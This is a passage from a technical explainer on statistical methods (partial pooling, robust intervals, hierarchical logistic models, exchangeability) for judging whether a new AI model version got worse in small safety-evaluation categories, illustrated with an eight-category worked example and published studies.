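The simplest 95% interval is the shrunken estimate plus or minus 1.96 posterior standard deviations. This gives −1.8 to −0.1 points for A and −2.2 to +1.4 for H. H's unpooled interval, −19.8 to −0.2, was more than five times as wide. The shorter interval assumes that μ and τ are exactly right and that the true changes follow a normal distribution, so it may overstate the gain in precision.

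Averaging over μ and τ with full Bayes widens the interval for H to roughly −5 to +2. Carl Morris proposed a simpler correction in 1983, which adds a term to the variance. The term increases with the amount of shrinkage and with the squared distance between the measured change and the value it is shrunk toward, and decreases as the number of categories grows. All three factors make the term larger for H, which has heavy shrinkage, a large distance and only seven other categories to draw on.

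The simple interval also depends on the normal prior. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that when the true values have the assumed spread but a different distribution, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true value as little as 74% of the time. This worst case occurs when the weight on a category's own data is close to zero. As a rule of thumb, they find that coverage is at least 90% when the weight is 0.3 or more. In the worked example, categories A to D meet this threshold, but E to H do not.

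To fix this, they keep the shrunken estimate but widen the interval enough to cover the worst distribution compatible with the estimated spread. They usually also constrain how heavy the distribution's tails are, which shortens the interval. With only the spread constraint, and with μ and τ treated as known, H's interval would be −4.1 to +3.3, about twice as long as the simple one. When they applied this method to the effects of US neighbourhoods on children's later incomes, the robust intervals were on average 12% to 25% as long as the unshrunken ones.

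They also simulated data with 100, 200 or 500 units and many different distributions of true values. With 100 units and normal noise, average coverage in the least favourable case was at least about 92% for the robust intervals and about 79% for the simple ones. The theory requires accurate estimates of μ and τ, which a developer with eight categories doesn't have, so the robust interval for H is still too narrow.

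Robust coverage is also an average over all categories. A method could cover seven categories 99% of the time and the eighth only 70% of the time and still average above 95%. The poorly covered categories are those whose true changes are far from the common average, and a developer cannot identify them from the data in advance. Armstrong and colleagues accept this because anyone who uses shrinkage has already put the group's accuracy ahead of each member's. That priority is hard to defend for a severe safety category, so the category's unpooled interval should appear beside the shrunken one.

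### Tests on classifiers and online experiments

In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used partial pooling to estimate the true difference in accuracy between two classifiers (programs that sort data into classes) on each of many datasets, a problem much like comparing model versions. They replaced the normal prior with a Student distribution, whose heavier tails allow a few datasets to differ greatly from the rest.

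In one simulation, the true differences clustered around 0.5 points on some datasets and 2 points on others, which violated the assumption of a single common peak. Partial pooling still cut the average squared error by about half with five datasets and by two-thirds with 50. The typical error fell from 1.9 points to between 1.1 and 1.3. In a second experiment with 54 artificial settings, where the true differences followed no standard distribution, the average reduction was about 60%.

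In the simulations, any difference of less than one point counted as practically equivalent, like a margin a developer would use. With 50 datasets and a true difference averaging half a point, the signed-rank test, a standard significance test, found a difference in about 25% of simulations. The hierarchical model never found one, and it found the classifiers equivalent about 40% of the time. It was less likely than the signed-rank test to detect real differences just above one point, but about as likely to detect differences larger than two.

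On 54 real datasets, the signed-rank test and the model reached opposite conclusions about two nearly identical decision-tree programs. The test found a highly significant difference because one program was usually slightly more accurate. The model gave a probability of equivalence that rounded to 100%, because almost all the differences were below one point. For another pair, the probability that one program was better was 87% or 95%, depending on the prior for how heavy the tails were. A developer using a 95% threshold would therefore have to justify the choice of prior, even with 54 datasets.

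*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) tested James-Stein shrinkage on 17 Facebook experiments with more than 20 million users in total. Each experiment compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message, such as a request to update the app, and measured how many people acted on it. The study treated the measured results as the truth, simulated new experiments a fifth of the size, and compared the shrunken and unshrunken estimates with that truth.

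Total squared error fell by about 15% on average and by about half in two experiments, and it did not increase in any. Dimmery and colleagues give two figures for the share of message versions whose estimates became more accurate, 85% in one place and around 90% in another. The versions that lost accuracy were mostly those with extreme effects, and their intervals also tended to contain the true value less often.

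They also report gains with as few as three message versions, and nearly the full gain with about ten. But their formula multiplies the amount of shrinkage by K − 3, where K is the number of versions, so with three versions there is no shrinkage, and gains are possible only with four or more. If test categories behaved like these messages, eight categories would be enough for most of the benefit.

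That condition may well not hold. The messages combined a few interchangeable images and pieces of text, so there was good reason to expect similar effects, and it mattered little to the people choosing the best message if an unusual one looked more ordinary than it was. Neither is true of safety evaluations. Dimmery and colleagues also warn that the basic method does poorly when most effects are near zero and a few are large, and they suggest a variant that shrinks extreme results less.

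### Whether partial pooling replaces corrections

Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers who use partial pooling usually don't need a separate correction for the number of comparisons. Partial pooling shrinks the differences between estimates proportionally more than it shrinks their standard deviations, so fewer differences look convincing. For a single category with a prior centred on zero, it multiplies the estimate's distance from zero, measured in standard errors, by √weight. This reduces A from 2.4 to 2.1 standard errors and H from 2.0 to 0.4.

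They tested this by simulating the coaching experiment 1,000 times, drawing the schools' true effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. In each simulation they compared all 28 pairs of schools. At least one pair differed significantly in 47% of the simulations with separate estimates, but in only 5% with partial pooling.

| Spread of true effects | Method | Significant comparisons | Correct sign, if significant |
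|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Partial pooling | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Partial pooling | 3% | 96% |

The simulation favoured partial pooling because the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. It shows that the method works when the model is right, but not how often a model of this kind is right.

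Partial pooling also adapts the amount of correction to the data. In a comparison of average maths scores across US states, where the real differences were large, it supported more confident claims than a correction for the false discovery rate. Gelman and colleagues see this as an advantage over classical corrections, which become stricter with every added comparison even when the data show that real differences are common. They accept that a classical correction may be reasonable when true effects are almost zero, as with claims that attractive parents have more daughters.

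Suppose nothing has changed in the worked example, and a developer holds μ at zero and τ at 0.96 and flags any category with at least a 95% probability of being worse. A or B then needs a measured fall of 1.9 standard errors to be flagged, and C or D needs 2.4, compared with 1.6 in an uncorrected test. The chance of at least one false flag is about 8%, compared with 34% for uncorrected tests and 5% for Bonferroni. Partial pooling therefore achieves most of Bonferroni's reduction in that chance, and it still flags A on the example's actual measurements, which Bonferroni does not.

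The loss of sensitivity is almost entirely in the small categories. Under the same rule, H would need a measured fall of about 44 points to be flagged, whereas Bonferroni with the exact test would flag a fall of 20. In practice, a fall that large would also raise the estimate of τ and lower the threshold. Even so, a developer who replaced Bonferroni with partial pooling could easily end up with a weaker check on the most severe category.

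Comparing pairs of schools also hides a problem that arises when a developer asks whether each category has got worse. The common average cancels out in a pairwise comparison, but not in a comparison with zero. If a new grader lowers every score by two points, μ will be close to −2, and partial pooling will pull the estimates for all eight categories toward a decline that never happened. The noisiest categories will move furthest, and the developer may flag several at once with more confidence than before.

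The examples Gelman and colleagues use mostly involve repeated measurements of one phenomenon, such as the same programme at eight schools, where nobody knew beforehand which effects would be larger. They warn that outcomes from several disparate domains may need more elaborate models. The categories in a system card range from coding to self-harm, so they are much closer to disparate domains than to repeated measurements of one phenomenon.

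## Pooling item-level results in one statistical model

The partial pooling described so far uses two numbers per category, the measured change and its standard error. For H these are −10 and 5, which do not show that the change comes from four flips, all in the same direction. A developer can instead fit one statistical model to every individual pass and fail. This model still shrinks noisy categories toward the rest, but it uses the actual counts.

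### What individual answers add

An item-level model assigns a probability to each pass or fail, so it does not need to assume that a category's measured change follows a normal distribution. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted such models to results from 22 agentic benchmarks. They warn that normal approximations are particularly misleading when AI models pass almost all or almost none of the items. This applies to most safety scores, which are close to 100%.

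An item-level model can also handle items that were run different numbers of times. If a developer ran some items ten times and others once, the model uses every answer and treats repeated answers to one item as related, whereas an analyst computing a category average has to choose how to weight them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes how uncertainty passes from single runs to tasks and then to groups of tasks, and separates an agent's run-to-run noise from differences between tasks.

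Item difficulty is often the largest source of variation. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which compares the same AI systems through an API and through a chat window, estimates a variance of 0.040 between items and 0.004 between systems. Giving each item its own difficulty in the model has the same benefit as pairing, and it still works when one version skipped some items.

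A single statistical model can also include many versions. Ten successive versions tested on eight categories provide 72 changes, rather than the eight in the worked example, for estimating how much categories usually vary. Developers would need to rerun old versions with the current grader, or the estimate would include changes in the test. Evaluators already fit statistical models on a much larger scale. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed 4,272 language models on 13,232 items from 56 academic subjects, using results in one subject to improve the estimates in others.

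### A logistic hierarchical model

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so these models usually add up effects on the log-odds scale. The odds of a pass are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1 and 88% about 2. For item i in category c, a suitable model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + a_c + u_i + (β + b_c + w_i) × new

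where "new" is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. The terms a_c, u_i, b_c and w_i each come from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, which the model estimates from the data. Statisticians call this a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM.

| Term | Meaning | What shrinkage pulls it toward |
|---|---|---|
| α | Log-odds of a pass for a typical item, old version | Nothing |
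| β | Change common to all categories | Nothing |
| a_c | How much easier category c is than average | The average category |
| b_c | How much more category c improved than the rest | The common change |
| u_i | How much easier item i is than its category | The category's average item |
| w_i | How much more item i improved than its category | The category's change |

The version-by-category interaction, b_c, measures how much a category's change differs from the overall change, β, so the category's total change is β + b_c. If a bad training run lowered every category equally, every b_c would be zero even though every category had become worse. A developer deciding about H therefore needs β + b_c, and should report b_c only to show whether the problem is specific to H.

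The item term may look like an extra complication, but in the simplest case it cancels out. Suppose each version answers each item once, and w_i is zero. If an item's odds of a pass are o for the old version, they are o × e^δ for the new one, where δ = β + b_c. The probability that the old version passes and the new one fails is

o / [(1 + o)(1 + o × e^δ)]

and the probability of the reverse is the same expression multiplied by e^δ. So whatever the item's difficulty, worsened and improved items occur in the ratio 1 to e^δ. Items that don't flip give no information about δ, as in McNemar's test. A's ratio of worsened to improved items was 1.27, so its estimated δ is −ln(1.27), or −0.24, before any shrinkage.

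H had no improved items, so its own estimate of δ is minus infinity. The hierarchical model can still use H by combining the chance of four worsened items out of four, which is 1/(1 + e^δ)⁴ for any value of δ, with the distribution of changes in the other categories. Applying the DerSimonian-Laird calculation to categories A to G gives a common change of −0.03 and a spread of 0.15 on the log-odds scale. With those values, H's estimated δ is −0.07.

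A developer making a release decision needs the result in percentage points, and the same change in log-odds can be large or small in points depending on the starting pass rate. Halving the odds lowers a pass rate of 50% to 33%, but lowers 99% only to 98%. The spread of pass rates within a category also matters. If half the items have a pass rate of 95% and half have 5%, halving the odds on every item lowers the average from 50% to only 46.5%. A developer should calculate the predicted change for each item and then average, instead of applying δ to the category's average score. The conversion is simpler in the paired example, where 10% of items flip and H's δ of −0.07 is a fall of about 0.4 points.

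The w_i term matters when items have repeated runs. Without it, the model assumes that the new version changes the odds of every item in a category by the same factor, and it treats 400 answers to 40 items as more evidence than they are. One run per item isn't enough to separate w_i from the randomness of the answers. Hardy and colleagues had to merge these two sources of variation because few combinations of task, model and scaffold in their data had repeated runs.

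### Shrinking scores and shrinking changes

Many published hierarchical models shrink each version's scores instead of the changes between versions, which can give very different estimates. Suppose category scores typically differ from their average by 20 points, and each version's score on H has a standard error of about five points. The weight on H's own data is 20²/(20² + 5²), or 94%, so shrinking the two scores separately leaves a fall of over nine points. Shrinking the change left only 0.4 points, because changes vary much less across categories than scores do. A developer who shrinks scores may think the model has corrected for H's noise when it has barely reduced it.

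Shrinking scores can also create a change where none exists. Suppose both versions have a true pass rate of 50% in a hard category whose neighbours average 90%, and the old version has answered 400 items but the new one only 40. If both score exactly 50%, shrinkage raises the old version's score to 50.6% and the new version's to 55.4%. The new version appears nearly five points better only because the developer tested it on fewer items.

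### HiBayES and its test cases

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has developed a package for fitting hierarchical models to test results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the package on three cases.

In one analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The statistical model estimated pass rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Its estimate of overall performance was midway between the two because it weights the subjects equally. The plain average weights all items equally, and it was about 78% because most items tested reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues describe the plain average as an overestimate, but the two figures are better seen as measures of different things.

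Another case compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items. Ordinary significance tests found GPT-4o better on DS-1000, a set of coding problems, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The hierarchical model gave the same result, with intervals of 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o on DS-1000, and 75% to 78% for Claude and 80% to 83% for GPT-4o on BoolQ. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because those two benchmarks each have about 1,000 items or more, and almost any sensible method would have found the same differences. The hierarchical model also shrinks each system's scores separately and has no item term, so it does not benefit from both systems having answered the same items. The model with b_c and u_i is more suitable for comparing versions.

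The remaining case used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. Four AI models made 11,650 attempts in total, about ten per task in each setting, and two of them ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A plain binomial model predicts more tasks with intermediate success rates, so Luettgau and colleagues tried a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a distribution that can be concentrated near 0 and 1. It had the best estimated accuracy on new data of the three statistical models they compared. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

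The HiBayES paper recommends calling two models different if their intervals don't overlap and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The equivalence rule is risky in small categories. If both versions passed 20 of 40 items, their intervals would be identical, but each would run from about 35% to 65%. Testing the change against a margin avoids this problem.

The paper also recommends the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, although its two question-answering cases had hundreds or thousands of items. A later paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tests this claim more directly. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

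- simple confidence intervals;
- an item-level bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws items at random and recalculates the result;
- a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups of related items;
- hierarchical Bayesian models fitted with HiBayES.

Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

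Stable estimates are valuable when each task is expensive, but they can be inaccurate. A prior that pulls estimates strongly toward zero will keep them stable as data become scarce, even when the true effect is large. The result supports using hierarchical models to estimate an effect shared by many tasks, such as that of reasoning effort, more strongly than it supports relying on them to detect an unusual drop in one small category.

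### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., report AI 800-3). The report distinguishes two things a score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's long-run performance on the exact items in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all items similar enough to have been in the test.

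Miller's error bars treat the items as a sample from a larger pool, so they are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, points out. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is more dangerous in use normally needs generalized accuracy, because users will enter prompts other than the 40 in H.

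Keller and colleagues compared GLMMs with "regression-free" methods, which average the scores directly, on simulated data and on results from 22 language models. The real results came from GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). For generalized accuracy, the two approaches gave similar estimates, but the GLMMs gave narrower intervals.

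The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In a standard GLMM, item difficulties follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, and items are independent once the model has accounted for difficulty and any grouping. NIST recommends GLMMs partly because evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the estimated difficulties were higher for chemistry than for physics or biology, so a model with one difficulty distribution for the whole test would be too simple. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

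GLMMs can also show where more testing would help. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. Their answers to each question were more consistent from run to run on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. A developer with money for more testing should therefore lean toward new questions for the table task and repeated runs for the logic task.

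### Using other topics to predict a score

A hierarchical model normally pulls each category toward an average. It could pull each one toward a prediction instead, based on what the developer knows about that category. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this idea on the accuracy of language models by topic. For topic g, their estimate is

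[σ_g²/(σ_g² + A)] × f(X_g) + [A/(σ_g² + A)] × Z_g

Here Z_g is the model's average score on the topic and σ_g² is the variance of that average. The prediction f(X_g) comes from a regression fitted to other topics' results, using features such as the topic's text and the model's stated confidence. A measures how far true scores typically are from the predictions. To estimate A, one averages (Z_g − f(X_g))² − σ_g² over all topics and replaces a negative result with zero. The full formula is the earlier shrinkage formula with f(X_g) in place of the common average.

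Fogliato and colleagues tested four small open models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, each covering between 40 and more than 200 topics. They treated scores on a full set as the truth, drew 1,000 smaller samples and compared the estimates from each sample with the full-set scores. On average, the combined estimate had 30% less squared error than the topic's direct average and 20% less than the regression alone. The direct average was usually more accurate than the regression for topics with more than 15 questions and less accurate for topics with fewer. The combined estimate moved toward whichever was more reliable.

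Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than those for the direct averages. On most datasets they contained the true score at least 90% of the time, while the direct intervals reached 95%. Part of the reduction in width may therefore have come from the intervals being slightly too narrow.

The method can also make estimates less accurate when there is already enough data. On free-text questions from BIG-bench, where most topics were large, the average squared error rose from 0.0010 to 0.0016, so the typical error rose from about 3.2 to 4.0 points. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the average squared error fell by more than half.

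The features describing each topic contributed little. Most of the regression's accuracy came from the model's identity and confidence, so in practice it pulled each topic's estimate roughly toward the model's own average. Other features might better predict changes between versions, such as whether the developer altered the training data for a category. Suppose that, based on past releases, H was predicted to fall by three points after such an alteration. If changes typically differed from their predictions by 0.96 points, H's estimate would be −3.2 instead of −0.4. A developer would need results from many releases to learn this relationship, since eight categories in one release would not be enough.

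*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) extends the approach to settings where grading is expensive. Another model grades every conversation in a category, and people grade a random sample. The developer corrects for the grading model's systematic errors by adding the average difference between the human and model grades in the sample to the model's average grade for the category. Kawano and colleagues adjust how much this estimate relies on the automatic grades, then shrink it toward the other categories. An extension uses the way categories nest within larger groups.

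They tested the method on a benchmark with 34 types of task and on PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by the users who had them. On both, shrinkage gave more accurate estimates than estimating each category separately, and the intervals had close to the intended coverage. They also developed a score for choosing between shrunken and separate estimates, which worked about as well as setting aside a sample to make that choice.

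In their experiments, estimates were biased when they sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of others but analysed the data as a random sample. Collecting more ratings didn't reduce the bias and made the intervals more misleading. Developers who grade flagged conversations could have the same problem.

### Checking the fitted model

Software usually fits these models by drawing thousands of combinations of values for the unknown terms, in proportion to how plausible each combination is. HiBayES runs four separate chains of draws and checks that they agree. With few categories, the draws often cover the possible values of the spread of b_c poorly, because a small spread forces all the b_c terms close to zero and the software has difficulty moving between small and large values of the spread. A common fix is to write b_c as the spread times a standard normal variable, which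 makes the calculation easier without changing the model.

Programs that look for the single most likely values can also estimate a spread of exactly zero, as in the eight-school coaching example, or fail to find an answer. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, planned to report a simpler model without the interaction if the full model failed, and to test the interaction separately. In a comparison of versions, a model without the interaction assumes that no category changed more than the rest, so it can't test whether any did. Fitting the full model with a reasonable prior on the spread is usually better.

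A prior can't make up for a badly designed comparison. The data from Hardy and colleagues cover 13 models and two scaffolds on the USACO programming benchmark, but only one model was run with both scaffolds. A hierarchical model will still produce separate estimates for models and scaffolds, although the data contain almost no information to separate them. The same problem arises when a developer tests the old version with an old scaffold and the new version with a new one.

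A posterior predictive check simulates new results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. On GAIA, a plain binomial model would simulate too many tasks with four or five successes in ten and too few with none or ten. In the worked example, with the average and spread estimated from A to G, all four of H's flips are for the worse in about 7% of simulated releases. Under the normal model, H falls ten points in about 2.5% of simulated releases. H's result is therefore less surprising when the model uses exact counts, but four flips are too few for the check to rule out much.

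The developer should also refit the model with different priors. The table shows the results for the worked example when the common change stays at −0.03 and only the spread of b_c varies.

| Spread in log-odds | Equivalent spread in points | Estimate for A | Estimate for H | Chance H fell by over three points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | -0.7 | -0.2 | under 0.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | -0.9 | -0.4 | under 0.1% |
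| 0.50 | 2.5 | -1.2 | -2.0 | 33% |
| 1.00 | 5.0 | -1.2 | -4.6 | 74% |

As with the normal model, the result for H depends almost entirely on the assumed spread. Some priors in HiBayES put about 95% of their probability on spreads below 0.2. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, and data from thousands of items per subject easily outweighed them, even with a 37-point gap between coding and reasoning. But if a developer used the same prior for the spread of changes, it could determine the result for H before the test began. Llewellyn and colleagues found that their results for adversarial prompts were sensitive only to particularly informative priors, but this may not hold for a category with four flips.

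*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) tests this kind of shrinkage in simulated trials of a drug that works in most groups of patients but not in one. For the group that looked worst in each trial, shrinkage reduced the typical error from 0.40 to 0.27 on a log scale and raised coverage from 81% to 91%. It also correctly identified the group where the drug failed in 63% of trials, up from 51%. But it made the drug look slightly effective in that group and raised the typical error there from 0.20 to 0.22.

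### Complexity, discretion and outside readers

Fitting an item-level model takes more skill than computing a table of standard errors, and a mistake in the code can go unnoticed, so a team needs someone who knows how to check the fit. Supporters fairly point out that the mathematics is old and well tested. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a 2025 talk, calls Miller's advice on error bars "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", since generalised linear models have existed for half a century.

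Analysts also have more choices to make, which affect the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviewers of scientific papers. In one comparison of factual correctness, averaging the scores for each paper gave a p-value of 0.046, while an item-level model gave one below 0.001. The study attributes this to the item-level model's greater statistical power. Another possible reason is that the model allowed papers to differ in their overall scores but not in the gap between reviewers. Omitting this variation, the equivalent of w_i, can make a result look more certain than it is.

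Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that a Bayesian analyst has to state the prior, so others can criticise it. Formal comparisons between statistical models can also limit the analyst's freedom. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without pooling across its five tasks and chose between them by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. In a system card, large categories would dominate this test. A and B contain 75% of the items in the worked example and H contains 0.4%, so a statistical model could score best while describing H badly. Choosing the statistical model and its priors before seeing the results is safer.

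The objection about opacity is harder to answer. A reader needs only a calculator to check a change and its standard error, but needs the data, the model and the priors to check a shrunken estimate. Stating the prior helps only if the developer also publishes enough information for readers to try a different one. Developers could do this without releasing sensitive prompts. For a test with one run per item, the total number of items and the numbers that got worse and better are enough to reproduce every estimate in the worked example.

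### When the normal model is enough

The table compares results on the worked example from the normal model, with a spread of 0.96 points, and the item-level model, with a spread of 0.15 in log-odds.

| Category | Estimate, normal model | Estimate, item-level model | Chance of being worse, normal | Chance of being worse, item-level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | -0.95 | -0.87 | 98% | 98% |
| B | +0.38 | +0.30 | 19% | 24% |
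| C | +0.45 | +0.26 | 26% | 33% |
| D | -0.22 | -0.24 | 62% | 66% |
| E | +0.33 | +0.11 | 35% | 44% |
| F | -0.27 | -0.28 | 62% | 65% |
| G | +0.28 | +0.06 | 38% | 47% |
| H | -0.40 | -0.37 | 67% | 69% |

No estimate differs by more than a quarter of a point, and the difference is unlikely to affect any decision. Most of it comes from slightly different estimates of the average and the spread, not from the treatment of individual answers. A developer can use the normal model and lose little when both versions answer the same items once, scores are well away from 0 and 100%, and most categories have dozens of flips.

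The item-level model is worth the extra work when scores are close to 100%, when items have unequal numbers of runs, or when the developer wants to learn from many past versions. Near 100%, the choice of scale matters more than the choice of software. Sharing a prior across categories in percentage points assumes that a one-point fall is as likely at a 99.9% pass rate as at 60%. Sharing it in log-odds assumes that the odds of a pass change by similar factors across categories, which seems more plausible for rare failures.

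The close agreement on H is not evidence that either estimate is right, because both models take more than 95% of H's estimate from the other seven categories. If H's true change has little to do with the changes in those categories, both estimates will be wrong in the same way. Kawano and colleagues note that the normal approximation and the assumed link between categories both matter most in the smallest ones. An item-level model removes the approximation but keeps the assumed link.

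## When categories should not share a prior

Estimating H almost entirely from the other seven categories makes sense only if the categories are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the developer had no reason to expect a different change in one category than in another.

### What exchangeability requires

Categories are exchangeable if the developer's prior for the whole list of true changes stays the same when someone shuffles the category names. The true changes can still be very different. One category could fall by ten points while the others stay put, as long as nobody could have said beforehand which one would fall. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* states the same condition in terms of labels, which must give no information, before the data arrive, about which effects are likely to be large.

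Bruno de Finetti proved that if the list of exchangeable categories could go on forever, their changes would behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution. This distribution is the shared prior, and the shrinkage model adds the assumption that it is normal.

Exchangeability depends on what someone knows, so it can hold for one person and fail for another. A contractor who sees only eight code names has no reason to treat H differently, but a colleague who knows about the training data may have a reason. A developer can check for exchangeability by writing down a prior for each category with the names hidden, then revealing the names and item counts. If the developer then wants to change some of the priors, the categories are not exchangeable for that developer.

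### How benchmarks break the assumption

The most obvious problem is that scores cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the old version scored 99.5% in one category and 60% in another. The first category can gain at most half a point, but the shared prior in the worked example gives it a 28% chance of gaining more than that. Nobody who knew the starting scores would expect both categories to change by a similar number of points.

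Safety and capability scores can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer trains a new version to refuse more readily, which raises four safety scores by three points and lowers four capability scores by three. The average change is zero and τ is three points. The estimate for a small safety category with a standard error of 5 points then keeps only 26% of the measured change, so its three-point gain will appear as 0.8 points on average. A shared prior also cannot represent the trade-off, because under it a fall in coding suggests a lower common average, which makes a fall in safety slightly more likely.

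A third case is a category that the new training targeted. Suppose the developer trained the model on G's subject, expected a large gain, and measured +8.0 in G instead of +2.5. With the other seven results unchanged, the DerSimonian-Laird calculation shrinks G's gain to 2.3 points, and the developer might conclude that the training had mostly failed. G also raises the common average from −0.05 to +0.32, so the estimates for the other categories are shrunk toward an improvement that came from G.

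Some categories are more closely related than others. Suppose H tests self-harm in long conversations and the developer also has a large test of self-harm in single prompts. If the changes in the two scores each have a prior spread of three points and a correlation of 0.8, a precisely measured three-point fall on single prompts should lower the expected change in H to −2.4 points. A shared prior gives that result no more influence on H than an equally precise result on a coding test.

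Grader errors can affect some categories and not others. Suppose the new version performs the same as the old one, but the judge model that grades four of the eight categories scores it two points too low. With precise measurements, the common average is −1 and the spread is one point. A small category that software grades correctly, with a measured change of zero and a standard error of 5, then gets an estimate of about −1. The developer could add a term for the judge to the statistical model, but couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the judge was too strict or the new version was worse in those four categories. People would have to regrade some of the answers to find out.

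### When the number of items predicts the change

The standard error can also help predict the true change. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied this problem in estimates of economic mobility for US Census tracts (small neighbourhoods). One measure was the chance that a Black child from a relatively poor family would reach the top fifth of the income distribution. Tracts with many such children had precise estimates, but they also tended to be poorer, with lower mobility. The tracts with noisy estimates therefore had higher true mobility on average, and ordinary shrinkage pulled their estimates toward a common mean that was too low for them.

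For a few of the 15 mobility measures, choosing tracts by their shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing them by the raw ones.

Severe safety categories could have the same problem in the other direction. They tend to have the fewest items, and if their scores also tend to fall further when a developer retrains a model, shrinkage will pull their noisy estimates toward an average that is too favourable. Opus 5's self-harm results were far worse on the smaller test, which is a similar relationship, but it involves scores rather than changes between versions.

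Chen's solution is to let the prior's mean and spread depend on the standard error s. In its simplest form, the estimate is

[s²/(τ(s)² + s²)] × μ(s) + [τ(s)²/(τ(s)² + s²)] × y

This is the usual shrinkage formula with μ and τ replaced by functions of s. A smooth curve fitted to the measured changes plotted against their standard errors gives an estimate of μ(s). Fitting a second curve to the squared distances from the first and subtracting s² gives an estimate of τ(s)². Chen's preferred version, called CLOSE, then rescales every result by these two curves and estimates the shape of the prior from the rescaled results instead of assuming it is normal.

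Suppose past releases showed that categories with fewer than 50 items fell by an average of two points, with a spread of four points. H's estimate would then be 0.61 × (−2) + 0.39 × (−10), or −5.1 points. The James-Stein calculation that gave H an estimate of −5.8 in effect assumed that τ(s) is proportional to s.

In a simulation based on the mobility data, CLOSE achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for all 15 measures. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures. In selecting high-mobility tracts, switching from ordinary shrinkage to CLOSE typically improved results 3.2 times as much as switching from no shrinkage to ordinary shrinkage.

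A developer with eight categories can't fit two curves, and in the worked example H is the only category with fewer than 160 items. But Chen's argument still shows that precision is the most important fact about a category to account for, because it also determines how strongly each estimate shrinks. If precision is linked to the true change, ignoring that link can make shrinkage worse than using the raw estimates. Ignoring other information, such as a category's subject, usually only makes shrinkage less useful.

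### Category H with and without the shared prior

Suppose the developer decides that H is unlike the other categories and gives it its own prior, with a mean of zero and a spread of five points. The weight on H's own data is then 25/(25 + 25), or one half, so its estimate is −5.0 points instead of −0.40. With the same measured result of four flips, the probability that H has got worse rises from 67% to 92%, and the probability that it has fallen by more than three points rises from 0.3% to 71%.

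Removing H from the shared prior also changes every other estimate. Without H, the DerSimonian-Laird Q statistic drops from 13.9 to 10.0, τ² drops from 0.92 to 0.54, and the common average rises from −0.05 to +0.01.

| Category | Estimate with H in the shared prior | Estimate without H |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | -0.95 | -0.82 |
| B | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| C | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| D | -0.22 | -0.13 |
| E | +0.33 | +0.25 |
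| F | -0.27 | -0.13 |
| G | +0.28 | +0.21 |

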